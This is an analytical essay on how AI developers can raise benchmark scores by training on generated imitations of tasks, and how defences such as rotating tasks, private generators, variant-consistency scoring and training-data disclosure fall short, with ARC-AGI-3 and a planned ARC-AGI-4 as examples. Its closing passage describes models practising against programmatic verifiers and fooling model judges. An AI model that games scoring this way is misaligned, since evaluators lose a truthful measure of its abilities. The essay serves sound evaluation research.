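The cause of the rise in scores is unknown. The most informative experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one with generated games and one with an equal amount of other practice, and test both on the hidden games. Only a developer could easily do this with a leading model. Outsiders could instead design games that are equally hard for people but use a different interface and new mechanics. If models scored much lower on those games, that would suggest the rise came from practice on the format.

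### New tasks at regular intervals

Some benchmarks replace their tasks every few months so that the answers can't have been in a model's training data. This works against leaks but does little when training densely covers the task space, because training that covers 95% of the space also covers about 95% of the new tasks that designers draw from it.

A new product can still resemble older ones. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could have learned a lot from the first *Slay the Spire*, even though it could not have read about the finished sequel.

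To stay ahead of training on generated tasks, benchmark designers have to invent new kinds of task, which is expensive. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people and kept 135. Participants received at least \$115 per session, so their fees alone probably exceeded \$50,000, or about \$400 per finished game. Yang and colleagues generated software tasks for less than three cents each. Generated games might cost more than that, but developers who imitate the benchmark for training don't need to test their games on people.

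### Private generators

A benchmark can also use a program to generate new tasks for every test, so that there is no fixed set to memorise. *Reasoning Gym* lists this as an advantage of its generators, along with unlimited training data. The two advantages conflict if the generator is public, because anyone can train a model on exactly the distribution that the test uses.

Keeping the generator private helps only if the kinds of rules it uses are hard to guess. *Continual-ARC* (2026) shows how much a model can improve by practicing on related rules. It used Hodel's RE-ARC generators, which build all their rules from one library of 160 functions, and tested a Qwen model on 100 tasks held out from training. Before this training, the model solved 18 of them, or 31 in a simpler harness. After learning from a stronger model's guidance on other RE-ARC tasks, it solved 47 to 52.

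Some of this gain came from learning to use the harness. Giving the untrained model the same guidance as text raised its results to between 22 and 33. The trained model still did clearly better, so it had also learned something about the tasks. A developer who never saw a private generator could get a similar benefit by guessing many of the functions behind it. ARC's designers have made such guesses easier by publishing the list of core knowledge concepts they use.

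### Close variants and consistency

Another defence gives credit for a task only if the model also solves several close variants. If each group has five variants and a model's results on them are independent, a model that solves each variant 98% of the time passes 90% of groups, while one that solves each 60% of the time passes only 8%. This exposes lucky guesses and shortcuts, such as the lists of train names that Helff and colleagues caught by renaming the trains.

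Models are also easy to train for consistency. A generator can turn one rule into thousands of variants, and the NVARC team already gave its model about 31 altered versions of each puzzle. A developer who expected scoring based on consistency could reward the model only when it solved every variant in a group. Variants are harder if they change the rule slightly so that a familiar answer becomes wrong. But Nguyen and Trinh's search program produces such variants automatically, so they could also enter the training data.

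### Disclosure of training data

Readers would know how to interpret a model's score if they had information about its training, although disclosing that information would not prevent practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have briefly disclosed such information about some of their models. The Foundation's contests go further by requiring entrants to publish their code and methods to win a prize, according to the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

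Commercial developers have no such obligation, and a short statement can omit the most relevant information. A company could truthfully say that it had used no ARC tasks even if it had trained on a million imitations of them. It might also have generated many kinds of games to improve its agents in general, and happened to include some games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

A useful disclosure would state whether the developer generated tasks in the benchmark's format, how many it used, and what they were based on. Readers would still have to trust the developer unless an auditor could search the training data. Even then, the search would be hard because there is no agreed way to measure how similar two rules are.

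### ARC-AGI-4

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require models to come up with new ideas and not just apply known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. The organisers think leading models can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and they cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

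How the Foundation scores an invention will largely determine whether the loop can defeat this test. If a program can do the scoring, developers can write a similar program and use it as a verifier. The model could then practise producing inventions that score well, which might or might not make it more inventive elsewhere. If scoring needs human judgement, developers would have to train with model judges, which are easier to fool. The loop would then be less reliable, but the benchmark would also be slower, more expensive and easier to dispute.
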